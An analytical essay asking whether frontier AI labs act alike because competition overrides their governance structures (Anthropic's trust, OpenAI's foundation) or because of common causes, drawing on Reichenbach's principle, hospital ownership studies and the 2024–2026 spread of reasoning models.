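# Why AI Labs Act Alike: Telling Competitive Override Apart from Common Causes

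## AI labs, their legal forms and the puzzle of parallel conduct

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. The best known in the West are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and their legal forms differ. An independent trust picks most of Anthropic's directors, and a charitable foundation controls OpenAI. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of ordinary listed companies, while xAI belongs to SpaceX. The people who set up the unusual structures at Anthropic and OpenAI did so because they thought AI could do enormous harm and didn't want profit alone to determine how their company developed it.

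Yet the labs often do similar things at about the same time. Competition lawyers call this parallel conduct, whatever the reason for it. For example, two of them went public within months of each other in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and would probably publish its prospectus before Anthropic set a price, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

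In its simplest form, the argument critics of the labs draw from cases like these is that labs with different structures behave alike, so their structures do not restrain them. "Structure" here means the legal form, charter, board, trust and voting rights that decide who controls a lab and for what purpose. The critics usually add that competition overrode the structures.

Some writers in the effective altruism movement, which has long ties to AI safety work, have argued this at length, and their case rests on more than the similarity of the labs' conduct. They argue mainly that frontier training costs so much that only big technology companies and large investors can pay for it, and that such backers will not stake billions on a lab that might hold back a finished product out of altruism. A lab that tried would lose its computing power to a less scrupulous rival. They also think legal structures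 are easy to get around, and that those that survive have not yet interfered with profit. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Even a board that cares about safety, they add, can persuade itself to race because it believes only a lab at the frontier can influence how AI turns out.

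These are serious reasons, and the OpenAI episode does show that an investor and employees had enough leverage to defeat a board with full legal authority within a week. But whether that leverage came from rivalry between labs is a separate question, and one board's defeat is little evidence of why five companies resemble each other.

The simple argument also combines two inferences. The first is that because the labs acted alike, structure made no difference. The second is that structure made no difference because competition overrode it. Either inference can fail without the other. American courts have dealt with a similar gap in cartel cases. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of conspiring to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that the parallel behaviour did not by itself suggest a conspiracy, because each company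 had its own reasons to stay in its territory.

### Who controls the five labs

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed that October for its share offering, describes two special shares that divide control of the company and carry no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business, including the election of the remaining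 directors.

The trust fills four of the seven board seats and the general vote fills three, according to the final prospectus (reported in Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, in shares with no vote on general matters. The founders' votes are new. Before the offering, common shareholders elected two directors and outside investors with preferred shares elected one (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). If most of the founders cannot agree how to cast the founders' share, its votes split the way the public's votes do. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

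Who can overrule whom depends on the issue. Under the terms in the S-1, the founders cannot use their 50.1% to vote out a director chosen by the trust. The trust has no vote on general shareholder business or on the other three board seats. But its four directors can outvote the other three, so the trust could in principle choose directors who would stop the chief executive, Dario Amodei, from doing something he wants to do.

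*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. That fits the design of the Class E shares, which go to employees other than the founders and carry votes only on certain limited matters. The original design also let large majorities of shareholders change the arrangement through "failsafe" provisions, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. But loops found no such override in the company's charter as it stood in early October 2026, and guessed that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not then published. If Mowshowitz is right, neither outside shareholders nor the founders alone can overrule the trust.

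Accounts of the trust's day-to-day powers differ too. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in a Swiss business magazine, the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, cites a passage in the S-1 under which the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if the trust acts through the directors it picks. Under the charter that loops described, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that those directors could block them. Such slow, indirect power could matter a great deal to a sale of the company but hardly at all to a release date.

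It also matters who the trustees are. The four sitting trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that trustees choose their own successors after giving notice to a board committee that includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

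OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. In October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, while the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and took a stake then worth about $130 billion. Under those terms the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and one of its committees oversees safety and security across the whole organisation. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to release the company from the nonprofit's control, which its leaders described as necessary to secure more investment, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after outside pressure. Critics had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. Nonprofit control thus survived the pressure to attract investment, at least in part because outsiders had a legal means of defending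 it.

Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no separate owners. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a class of shares with ten votes each, which has long given Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, a small majority of the votes between them. Meta has the same kind of shares, which give Mark Zuckerberg alone well over half the votes. Neither company has a trust or foundation that could overrule its management on grounds of public benefit.

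Elon Musk's lab xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company, became a benefit corporation a month later, and quietly gave up that status in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI continued to call itself a benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI until May 2025. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, and Musk has long held most of SpaceX's votes.

The five companies differ less than their legal labels suggest. Founders now hold a majority of the general shareholder vote at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and Anthropic and OpenAI share a corporate form. The real differences are Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation, both of which work by choosing directors. This weakens the first premise of the simple argument, because similar behaviour from similarly controlled companies is not very puzzling. Anthropic's founders gained their current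 share of the vote just before the company's offering, which closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), so it cannot explain anything the company did earlier. A comparison of two labs' conduct in early 2024, for example, has to use their structures at that time, when xAI was still a benefit corporation.

### Why two labs' acts can go together

If the labs' legal structures do differ enough to make their similar conduct interesting, what can we infer from the similarity? The philosopher Hans Reichenbach addressed the general form of this question in *The Direction of Time* (1956) with his common cause principle. Roughly, if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, either one of them influences the other or something else influences both.

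Two cafés on the same street can often raise prices in the same month without either reacting to the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. The wholesale price of coffee beans jumps in one month out of five. In those months each café raises its prices with probability 0.8, and in other months with probability 0.05. Each café therefore raises its prices in 20% of months (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05). If their price rises were statistically independent, both would raise prices together in 4% of months (0.2 × 0.2). Because both respond to the price of beans, they do so in 13% of months (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05²), more than three times as often.

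In symbols, write *A* and *B* for the two price rises and *C* for the jump in bean prices. The pattern that calls for explanation is

P(*A* and *B*) > P(*A*) × P(*B*).

What marks *C* as a full common cause is that the excess vanishes once we know whether *C* happened:

P(*A* and *B* | *C*) = P(*A* | *C*) × P(*B* | *C*),

and likewise for the months without *C*. In a month of dear beans, the second café raises its prices with probability 0.8 whether or not the first has done so. Reichenbach's term for this was screening off. If the cafés still moved together in months when bean prices held steady, that would be a reason to suspect that one was watching the other, or that they shared some other cause, such as a landlord.

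Suppose a charity owns one of the cafés, under a charter that promises affordable coffee. A passer-by who sees both prices go up may conclude that the promise has no effect against commercial pressure. But more expensive beans would also raise both prices. The charter may even be working, if the charity added 10 pence to a cup where a private owner would have added 30. "Both raised their prices" is too coarse a description to show this difference, and "both labs released a powerful model" or "both labs revised their safety policy" may be just as coarse.

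Reichenbach's principle has a known weakness that is especially relevant to AI labs. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen over the centuries and are therefore correlated, though neither affects the other and they need not share a cause. Nearly everything about AI labs has been rising, including spending, staff, revenue and the number of models released. Two rising trends will correlate whatever their causes, so timing and detail are better evidence of a causal connection than a shared direction.

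Selection is a problem too. People remember when the labs moved together and seldom write about when they did not. A lab whose legal structure did hold it back might also have run short of money and stopped being counted as a frontier lab. The remaining labs would then look alike even if legal structures often do constrain labs. That would still be an effect of competition, but competition would have removed the constrained labs from the group without making any board give way.

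### The rival explanations

In a hypothetical case, an independent trust chooses most of Lab A's directors, while its founder controls Lab B. In the same spring, both labs cut pre-release testing of new models from eight weeks to four. At least seven different explanations could account for the two cuts.

- Competitive override: Lab A's structure would have kept the eight weeks, but pressure from Lab B stopped it from doing so. This is a claim about what Lab A would have done without rivals, which is why nobody can read it off the act itself.
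- Inactive structure: Lab A would have gone down to four weeks even if Lab B had never existed. Perhaps its trustees choose directors and have no view on testing schedules. There was then nothing to override.
- Shared discoveries: someone publishes an automated testing method that finds in four weeks what used to take eight, and both labs adopt it.
- Shared staff: Lab B's head of testing takes a job at Lab A and brings the shorter schedule along.
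- Shared investors and suppliers: one cloud company finances both labs and rents them their chips, on terms that make every idle week expensive.
- Shared government demand: a defence ministry invites bids with a delivery date that neither lab can meet if it tests for eight weeks.
- Learning from others: Lab A sees that Lab B's four-week models cause no trouble and decides that its own extra weeks were a waste. It is reacting to Lab B, but it would have found the information just as useful had Lab B been a university with nothing to sell.

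Discoveries, staff, investors, suppliers and government demand are possible common causes, meaning factors outside the labs' rivalry that lead several labs to act the same way. They play the same role as the bean price. Learning is harder to classify, because one lab does influence another, but not by threatening to take its customers.

Which explanation is right matters because each calls for a different response. If competition overrode Lab A's trust, a law or agreement that binds both labs could restore the trust's force, while rewriting its charter would achieve little. If the structure was inactive, the charter needs fixing, and easing competition would not change the four weeks. If a better testing method explains the change, there may be nothing to fix.

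Several of these explanations can be true at once, and some feed into others, as the share offerings of 2026 illustrate. By Zinner's account, Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due in the twelve months after September 2026 and roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Every frontier lab needs a great deal of computing power, so the need for capital is a common cause. But competition adds to that need, because the bills are as large as they are partly because rivals are buying too. Axios suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might both benefit from listing after SpaceX, since investors would already have seen how new rules for admitting companies to stock indexes worked in practice, which is close to learning from others. A public benefit corporation is free to list on a stock market, so that part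 of Anthropic's structure may have been inactive. The fact that several labs turned to the market in the same year does not show whether the trust's directors would have preferred to stay private in a world without rivals.

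## What would count as competition overriding structure

Nobody can directly observe what a lab would have done without rivals. But the claim that competition overrode its structure has several parts, and outsiders can often check one or two of them, which is enough to rule out many cases.

### Four conditions for an override

For any one decision, competition overrode structure only if

1. a constraint existed, meaning that some person or body had the power to stop or change what the lab did;
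2. the constraint applied to the decision in question;
3. it pointed the other way, so that without rivals whoever held the power would have decided differently;
4. it gave way because of rivals.

In the hypothetical example, Lab A cut its testing from eight weeks to four in the same spring as Lab B. That cut could fail any of these conditions.

Lab A may have had no constraint for competition to override. Its charter might state a purpose that nobody has the power to enforce, or the lab might have dropped the constraint earlier. For example, xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024, so competition can't have overridden that status in anything xAI did afterwards. The decision to give it up might itself be a case of override, but to judge that, one would have to ask what the status had been stopping xAI from doing.

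A real constraint may also not affect the decision. Suppose the trust can replace Lab A's directors, but the head of research sets the testing schedule and the directors never see it. Something like this is quite possible for release dates at Anthropic, whose trustees have no authority over daily management. But power can affect a decision without anyone using it. If Lab A's managers had kept to eight weeks because they expected the directors to object to anything shorter, the constraint applied to the schedule even if the board never voted on it.

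The constraint and competition might both have led to the same act, and the obvious sign of that would be approval by the board or trust itself. If Lab A's directors looked at past test results, decided that four weeks were enough and voted for the change, there was nothing to override. But directors can also approve something because of rivals. Suppose the seven directors voted 5 to 2 for the shorter schedule, and three of the five said they would have kept eight weeks if Lab B had (the numbers are invented). If Lab B had kept eight weeks, the vote would have gone 5 to 2 the other way, so competition changed the outcome through a proper vote of an independent board.

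That still counts as an override, because the structure would have produced a different decision without rivals, and the definition requires nothing more. Some people would hesitate to call it one, because the directors may be doing their job as they see it. A board whose job is to make AI turn out well for humanity might sincerely conclude that a lab that falls behind can no longer help. But the remedy is the same as if managers had ignored the board, namely a rule that binds both labs. So when a board approves a decision, we need to know why the directors approved it before we can tell whether competition overrode the structure.

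Finally, the constraint may have given way for some other reason, such as a defence ministry's delivery date. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is a difficult case. The board's power to dismiss Sam Altman was clearly a constraint that pointed against his reinstatement, and it gave way when nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Although Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, the threat was credible only because another company would pay the staff to do similar work, so competition for staff played a part. But the board does not seem to have backed down for fear that a rival would release a better model, which is what people usually mean by a race.

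### Comparing labs under low and high rivalry

Outsiders rarely learn what directors say to each other. What they can do is compare labs that have different structures, at times when rivalry was weak and at times when it was strong. A simple model shows what to look for:

*Y* = *a* + *bS* + *cR* + *dSR* + *u*.

*Y* is how much restraint a lab shows. *S* is 1 for a mission-governed lab, such as one with an independent trust, and 0 for a conventional one. *R* is the strength of rivalry, here 0 for low and 1 for high. The shock *u* is anything else that affects all labs alike in a given period, such as a discovery or a new government customer. *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are constants. A conventional lab under low rivalry has restraint *a*, and a mission-governed structure adds *b*. High rivalry changes every lab's restraint by *c* and the effect of the structure by *d*.

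A conventional lab therefore scores *a* + *cR* + *u*, and a mission-governed lab scores *a* + *b* + *cR* + *dR* + *u*. Subtracting one from the other leaves a gap of

*b* + *dR*.

*c* and *u* have dropped out, so a shock that hits all labs equally cannot change the gap. Override means that *b* is positive when rivalry is low and that *b* + *dR* shrinks towards zero as rivalry rises, which requires a negative *d*. A positive *b* suggests that a constraint exists, applies and points towards restraint, while a negative *d* suggests that it weakens as rivalry rises.

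The invented scores below rate restraint from 0 to 10. A lab scores 0 if it releases every model the day it is ready, and 10 if it holds each one back until outside testers are satisfied. Each pair lists the mission-governed lab's score first.

| Explanation | Low rivalry | High rivalry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive override | 7 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 3, then 0 |
| Common shock, structure intact | 7 and 4 | 6 and 3 | 3, then 3 |
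| Inactive structure | 4 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 0, then 0 |

In the override row, *a* is 4 and *b* is 3. The conventional lab loses one point between the two periods, so *c* and *u* sum to −1. The mission-governed lab loses four points. One matches the conventional lab's loss, and the other three are all that the mission-governed lab's structure used to add, so *d* is −3.

When the scores are 6 and 3, both labs have lost one point, so *d* is zero and the structure makes as much difference as it did before. A critic who looked only at the mission-governed lab would see it become less careful as competition grew, and might well call that an override. The scores don't show whether the lost point came from a shock or from rivalry that made all labs less careful by the same amount, because the two arrived together. If it was rivalry, competition did some harm but did not override the structure.

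The scores 3 and 3 appear twice in the table, so someone who sees only today's labs, under high rivalry, cannot tell whether competition removed a three-point difference or there never was one. Similar conduct alone therefore does not show that competition overrode structure.

A shrinking gap can mislead as well. If a new law forced conventional labs to be as careful as mission-governed ones, the scores would go from 7 and 4 to 7 and 7. The gap would close as it does in an override, so it matters which lab moved. Shocks can also affect labs unequally. Suppose an automated method finds in three weeks everything that testers used to find in eight. A lab that had been testing for eight weeks cuts five, while a lab that had been testing for four cuts only one. If *Y* counts weeks, it looks as if competition had overridden the careful lab's structure. The model excludes this problem by assuming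 that *u* has the same effect on every lab. Measuring the dangers a lab leaves unchecked, instead of the weeks it spends checking, would partly solve it.

What *S* measures is also uncertain. People who worry about AI are more likely to set up a trust, so *b* may reflect the founders' attitudes as much as the trust's powers. If the founders became less worried as their company grew, the gap would close even if nobody had tested those powers.

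### Evidence from American hospitals

Economists have run tests of this sort on American hospitals, which may be nonprofit, for-profit or government-owned and often compete in the same city. A nonprofit hospital can make a profit, but the law bars it from paying it out to the people who control the hospital. The economists tested whether this restriction makes nonprofit hospitals respond less to money than for-profit ones do.

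*Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan 2000) studies a change in California's hospital funding. In 1990 the state began to pay extra to hospitals where at least 25% of costs came from patients who were uninsured or covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A hospital that qualified received between $240 and $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient spent there, and a typical hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million a year by attracting a few more such patients. The programme did almost nothing to make uninsured patients more profitable.

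Duggan followed 397 general hospitals from 1988 to 1995 and compared those above or fairly near the threshold with those too far below it to have much chance of qualifying. Medicaid also enrolled many more people in those years, a common shock that would have sent more Medicaid patients to hospitals whatever their incentives. Duggan used patients' race and postcode to estimate how many each hospital would have received for that reason, and adjusted for it.

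After the programme began, for-profit hospitals above or near the threshold admitted about 542 more Medicaid patients a year than the comparison with other for-profits would predict, a large increase given that the average hospital admitted about 1,970. The nonprofits' response was larger by 161 patients, a difference that could easily be chance. The government hospitals' response was smaller by 628, which means they did not respond at all. None of the three groups showed a significant rise in uninsured patients. Private hospitals of both kinds had sought the patients who had become profitable and left the others to the public hospitals.

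The hospitals' use of the money supports the same conclusion. For every $100 of extra payments, nonprofits added $85 to their net worth and for-profits added $100, mostly as financial assets. The difference is not statistically significant, but the estimate is so imprecise (its standard error is $53) that the study could have missed a large one. The nonprofits' spending is stronger evidence. If their managers had been waiting for money to improve care, one would expect spending to rise with the payments, and it did not. Duggan concluded that these managers were no more altruistic than managers of for-profit hospitals. Government hospitals differed because local governments cut their subsidies by about a dollar for every dollar the programme paid the hospitals. Ownership made a large difference there because it determined who could take the money, not because of anyone's sense of mission.

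In terms of the model, Duggan found a *b* close to zero, averaged over hospitals with all sorts of neighbours. That fits an inactive structure, but it could also fit an override, if the nonprofits behaved like for-profits mainly because they competed with them. *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals* (Duggan, 2002) examined this possibility by comparing nonprofits that had many for-profit hospitals nearby with nonprofits that had few. Those with many responded significantly more to the same programme, and neither tighter finances nor other observable differences between the areas explained why. Duggan concluded that nonprofits "mimic" for-profits when they actively compete with them.

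Duggan's working-paper version (2000) also reported that nonprofits' governing boards varied between areas in a way consistent with for-profit neighbours making nonprofits more profit-oriented. If competition affects who sits on the board, the directors may sincerely approve something that a board in a less competitive market would have refused.

A difference among nonprofits is only half of the test. If for-profits also pursued profit more in areas with many for-profits, the gap between the two kinds of hospital might be the same everywhere. *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2007) examined both kinds, using surveys from 1988 to 2005 that recorded which of 45 medical services each hospital offered. Nonprofits were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones where for-profits had more than 15% of the market than where they had less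 than 10%. Open-heart surgery was one of the most profitable services, and psychiatric emergency care one of the least. For-profits showed no systematic difference between the two kinds of market. The gap was therefore narrower where for-profits were common, because nonprofits behaved more like for-profits there. The gap in the override row of the table closes in a similar way, with the mission-governed lab losing four points and the conventional lab only one.

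Horwitz and Nichols favoured the explanation that for-profit neighbours attract the patients who pay well. The nonprofit then loses the surplus that used to cover its loss-making services and has to drop some of them to break even, even if nobody there has changed their mind. They contrasted this with the theory that nonprofits are "for-profits in disguise", run for the benefit of their doctors. Under that theory, a nonprofit's neighbours should make no difference to it, which is what the model predicts for an inactive structure. The main weakness of the study is that hospitals choose where to open, so for-profits may cluster in places where any hospital would offer the profitable services. The pattern held under several methods of allowing for this, including some that compared the same hospitals over time.

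Silverman and Skinner, in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, studied how hospitals classified Medicare patients with pneumonia and similar infections. Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, paid about $2,000 more for the most expensive category, which gave hospitals an incentive to put patients there who did not belong. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the top category rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofits, 23 at for-profits and 37 at hospitals that had converted to for-profit status. So conduct did differ by legal form. But there was some evidence that nonprofits in heavily for-profit markets were almost as likely as for-profits to misclassify patients. After 1996, the practice declined sharply because of lawsuits and bad publicity, which were unrelated to hospitals' legal form.

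Other hospital studies fit the override explanation less well. If competition stops nonprofits from being generous, they should give more charity care when they face less competition. The economists Capps, Carlton and David found no evidence in California that nonprofits with more market power did so, which means nonprofit structure seems to have no effect on that kind of generosity. In later work on public hospitals taken over by private operators, Duggan and co-authors found that the new operators took in fewer Medicaid patients. The total number of Medicaid patients treated in an area fell only where there were few competing hospitals, so less competition went with worse access for the poor.

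Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, used changes in state laws on when a nonprofit hospital may convert to a for-profit. Because no single hospital decides state law, this partly avoids the problem that people with a mission choose a mission-governed structure. For-profit orientation reduced spending on emergency rooms and Medicaid patients, so the legal form did restrain these hospitals. Nonprofits near a converting hospital then had more emergency visits and spent more on them. They did not copy the converted hospital's cuts, though they may have had little choice about taking the patients it no longer served.

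In these studies, competition seems to have overridden the effect of nonprofit status on which services were offered, but the status seems to have had no effect on charity care to begin with. This makes it hard to say that competition overrides nonprofit status in general, or that the status never mattered.

### What carries over to AI labs

The method of the hospital studies carries over best to AI labs. Researchers would find a change that gives all labs the same new incentive, compare how labs with different structures respond, and check whether the gap between them depends on how much rivalry they face. The hospital studies also show that a structure can affect one decision and have no effect on another in the same organisation, so "does Anthropic's trust work?" is probably too broad a question. They also show how competition might override a lab's structure without open conflict, either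 by taking away the revenue that paid for caution or by changing what sort of person the lab puts on its board.

The size of the effects Duggan found does not transfer to AI labs. Duggan studied hundreds of hospitals, and the amount of competition they faced differed from town to town. The few frontier labs compete in nearly a single world market, so rivalry mostly rises for all of them at once. Researchers therefore have to compare earlier years with later ones, when much else has also changed. California's programme also started at a known time and paid by a published formula, whereas nobody can say exactly what a lab gains by releasing a model a month sooner.

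Unlike nonprofit hospitals, Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company can legally pay profits to shareholders, which might be a reason to expect weaker restraint from them. But nonprofit law does not by itself give a hospital anything like Anthropic's trust.

An organization can also respond to money without lacking restraint. When California's private hospitals pursued the extra payments, they treated more Medicaid patients, which is partly what the state wanted. A lab that cuts its testing to win a contract may be responding to money in the same way, with much worse results. Studies of how nonprofits react to prices are therefore weak evidence of how a safety-minded board would act if it believed a release was dangerous.

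### Ethics teams at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) applies the idea of override directly to AI companies, though "structure" here means ethics teams, safety frameworks and internal reviews, not legal form. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public material, including company policies, statements by executives and employees, journalism and academic work. For each company, he recorded what ethics structures it had, whether they could influence decisions, how much competitive pressure it faced, whether staff could raise concerns or delay a product, and how things turned out. He coded the material alone and had no interviews or internal records.

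Frimpong found that all four companies had visible ethics structures, but these had little power over strategic decisions when pressure to release products was high. He calls this ethics suppression, to distinguish it from ethics washing, where a company adopts ethical language mainly for show. The Google case rests largely on the departures of ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the OpenAI case on the resignations of safety researchers and the 2023 crisis.

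The study has no low-pressure case. Frimpong chose companies that faced substantial competitive pressure and already had documented controversies or internal disputes over AI, so he selected for both the supposed cause and something close to the supposed effect. All four companies also had ethics structures, so *S* and *R* are both 1 throughout in the model, and there is nothing to compare them with. If *S* stands for legal form instead, OpenAI differs from the other three, but the comparison is still only between labs under high rivalry, where override and inactive structure both give 3 and 3.

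Some of Frimpong's own findings suggest an inactive structure. He reports that the ethics teams often had only an advisory role. A team that can only advise cannot stop a release, with or without rivals, so the requirement that a constraint existed is not met. Frimpong also found less visible conflict over governance at Microsoft, but still used the company to illustrate that mature oversight can come under strain. The lack of much visible trouble under strong competition could equally mean that Microsoft's oversight held.

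Some of the evidence also fits the claims poorly. Frimpong says Google restructured its responsible-innovation teams and cut ethics work, and cites a 2019 *Forbes* article as support. But the article's headline is about Google scrapping an ethics board after employees protested, and employee protest is a different pressure from competition with rivals.

Frimpong set out to build a theory and said that his design was not meant to establish causes. His questions about who can delay a release and whom the safety reviewers report to are good ways to find out whether a constraint existed and applied. But to separate override from the alternatives, he would have needed to compare those companies' decisions with ones they made under less pressure, perhaps before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and set off the present race. Part of his Google evidence comes from that earlier period, since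 Gebru left in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021. Google had competitors in language models then too, but far less reason to hurry, so if the two departures show that its ethics researchers had little power, they suggest that this was already true before the race began.

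## Shared discoveries and staff who change labs

The race that began in late 2022 increased the pressure on every lab, but the same years brought technical discoveries that every lab could use. How much these discoveries explain the labs' similar behavior depends partly on how they spread between labs.

### How a technique reaches rival labs

Publication is the simplest way for a discovery to spread between labs. A paper reaches every lab on the same day, so labs with no ties to its authors should adopt the technique too, as should universities and companies abroad. How long each takes should depend mainly on how hard the technique is to build. They will probably also copy some of the paper's arbitrary details.

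A lab can also learn a technique by studying a rival's product, starting on the day of release, but only from what users can see. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to improve its own Kimi K3. In government tests, Kimi K3 had strong general scores but was well behind the leading American models at hacking. Fable's safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking with it, so a model trained on its answers would probably lack that skill. The gap is consistent with the accusation, but it would also appear if Moonshot had put less work into hacking skills.

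Labs that read the same older papers and buy similar chips may independently make the same discovery. The later lab will then have started work before the earlier one announced anything, so the gap between their announcements can be shorter than the time needed to do the work. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Fast Company Middle East noted that nobody had suggested it borrowed from Opus. Training and testing a frontier model takes more than a week, so whatever the two models have in common must have an earlier source.

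Practices can also spread without any publication or release, because people who change labs know things like which experiments failed and how their old team organised its testing. A practice that spreads this way should turn up at labs that hired from the lab where it began, some time after the new staff arrive, and not at other labs.

### Reasoning models after o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, which is a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, this means giving the model a maths problem, letting it try many times and rewarding the attempts that end in the right answer. Over many rounds, useful habits such as checking a step or starting again become more common. OpenAI published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training of this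 kind and with more time to think about each question. It kept the details of the training secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Other labs' first public reasoning models followed within six months.

| Lab | Model | Release | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 11 |
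| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 |

Meta still had none when it released its first Llama 4 models in April 2025.

The approach probably spread by several routes. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models answer better when they write out their steps. In August 2024, a month before o1, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind published a study of how best to use extra computing power while a model is answering, so Google had a head start. Rivals could not see o1's raw reasoning, which made it hard to copy directly, but they could see that the approach worked, so they knew where to spend their money.

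On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released its full R1 model with a paper describing the method. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a very small model for about $30 of computing. Grok 3 came out four weeks after the paper, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five weeks after. These releases came so soon that xAI and Anthropic had almost certainly begun work before the paper appeared, though it may have helped them finish.

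The order of the releases has little to do with legal form. Anthropic, which has a trust, and xAI, which had given up its benefit status nine months before, released theirs a week apart. Google and Meta are both ordinary listed companies, yet Google was the quickest of OpenAI's big Western rivals and Meta the slowest. It also isn't clear that any lab's structure stood in the way, since the release dates are no evidence that anyone on a board wanted to wait. Rivalry may well have made the labs hurry, but that would be an override only if a lab's structure had opposed the release.

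Release dates are also a poor guide to when a lab learned something. In an invented example, Lab A releases a new technique in September. Lab B first hears of it then, takes five months to build its own version, and releases it in February. Lab C, which had been working on the same idea independently, finishes in October but tests for four months and also releases in February. Anyone who used the five-month lag to measure how fast ideas spread would treat the two labs alike, wrongly counting Lab C's months of testing as time it spent without the technique.

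More recent measurements suggest that labs now catch up with each other faster. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of model capability. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 led that index for about a year and o1 for just over three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks. A model may also be overtaken by its own maker's next model, so seven weeks is not exactly the time rivals need to catch up. Epoch AI has also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Neither figure shows that the labs use the same techniques, because two models can get similar scores in different ways.

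### When the discovery is a danger

A shared discovery can also give labs a reason to hold back. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to about 40 organisations, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's hacking ability as the main reason. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. A footnote adds that the decision did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities.

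Anthropic held back a finished product in the middle of a race, and investors still bought into its share offering that November. This counts against the argument that investors will not back a lab that might hold back a product. But the restriction may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems, because a model considered too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

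OpenAI began restricting some of its security tools through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the programme was not a response to that announcement. On 14 April OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests, and limited it to vetted defenders. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) argued that the company's safeguards were good enough for broad release of its general models, and objected to anyone deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves".

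Early press coverage made the two labs look more alike than they were. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published two days after the Mythos announcement, originally reported that OpenAI was staggering the release of its new model. Axios then corrected the article to say that OpenAI was restricting a separate security product.

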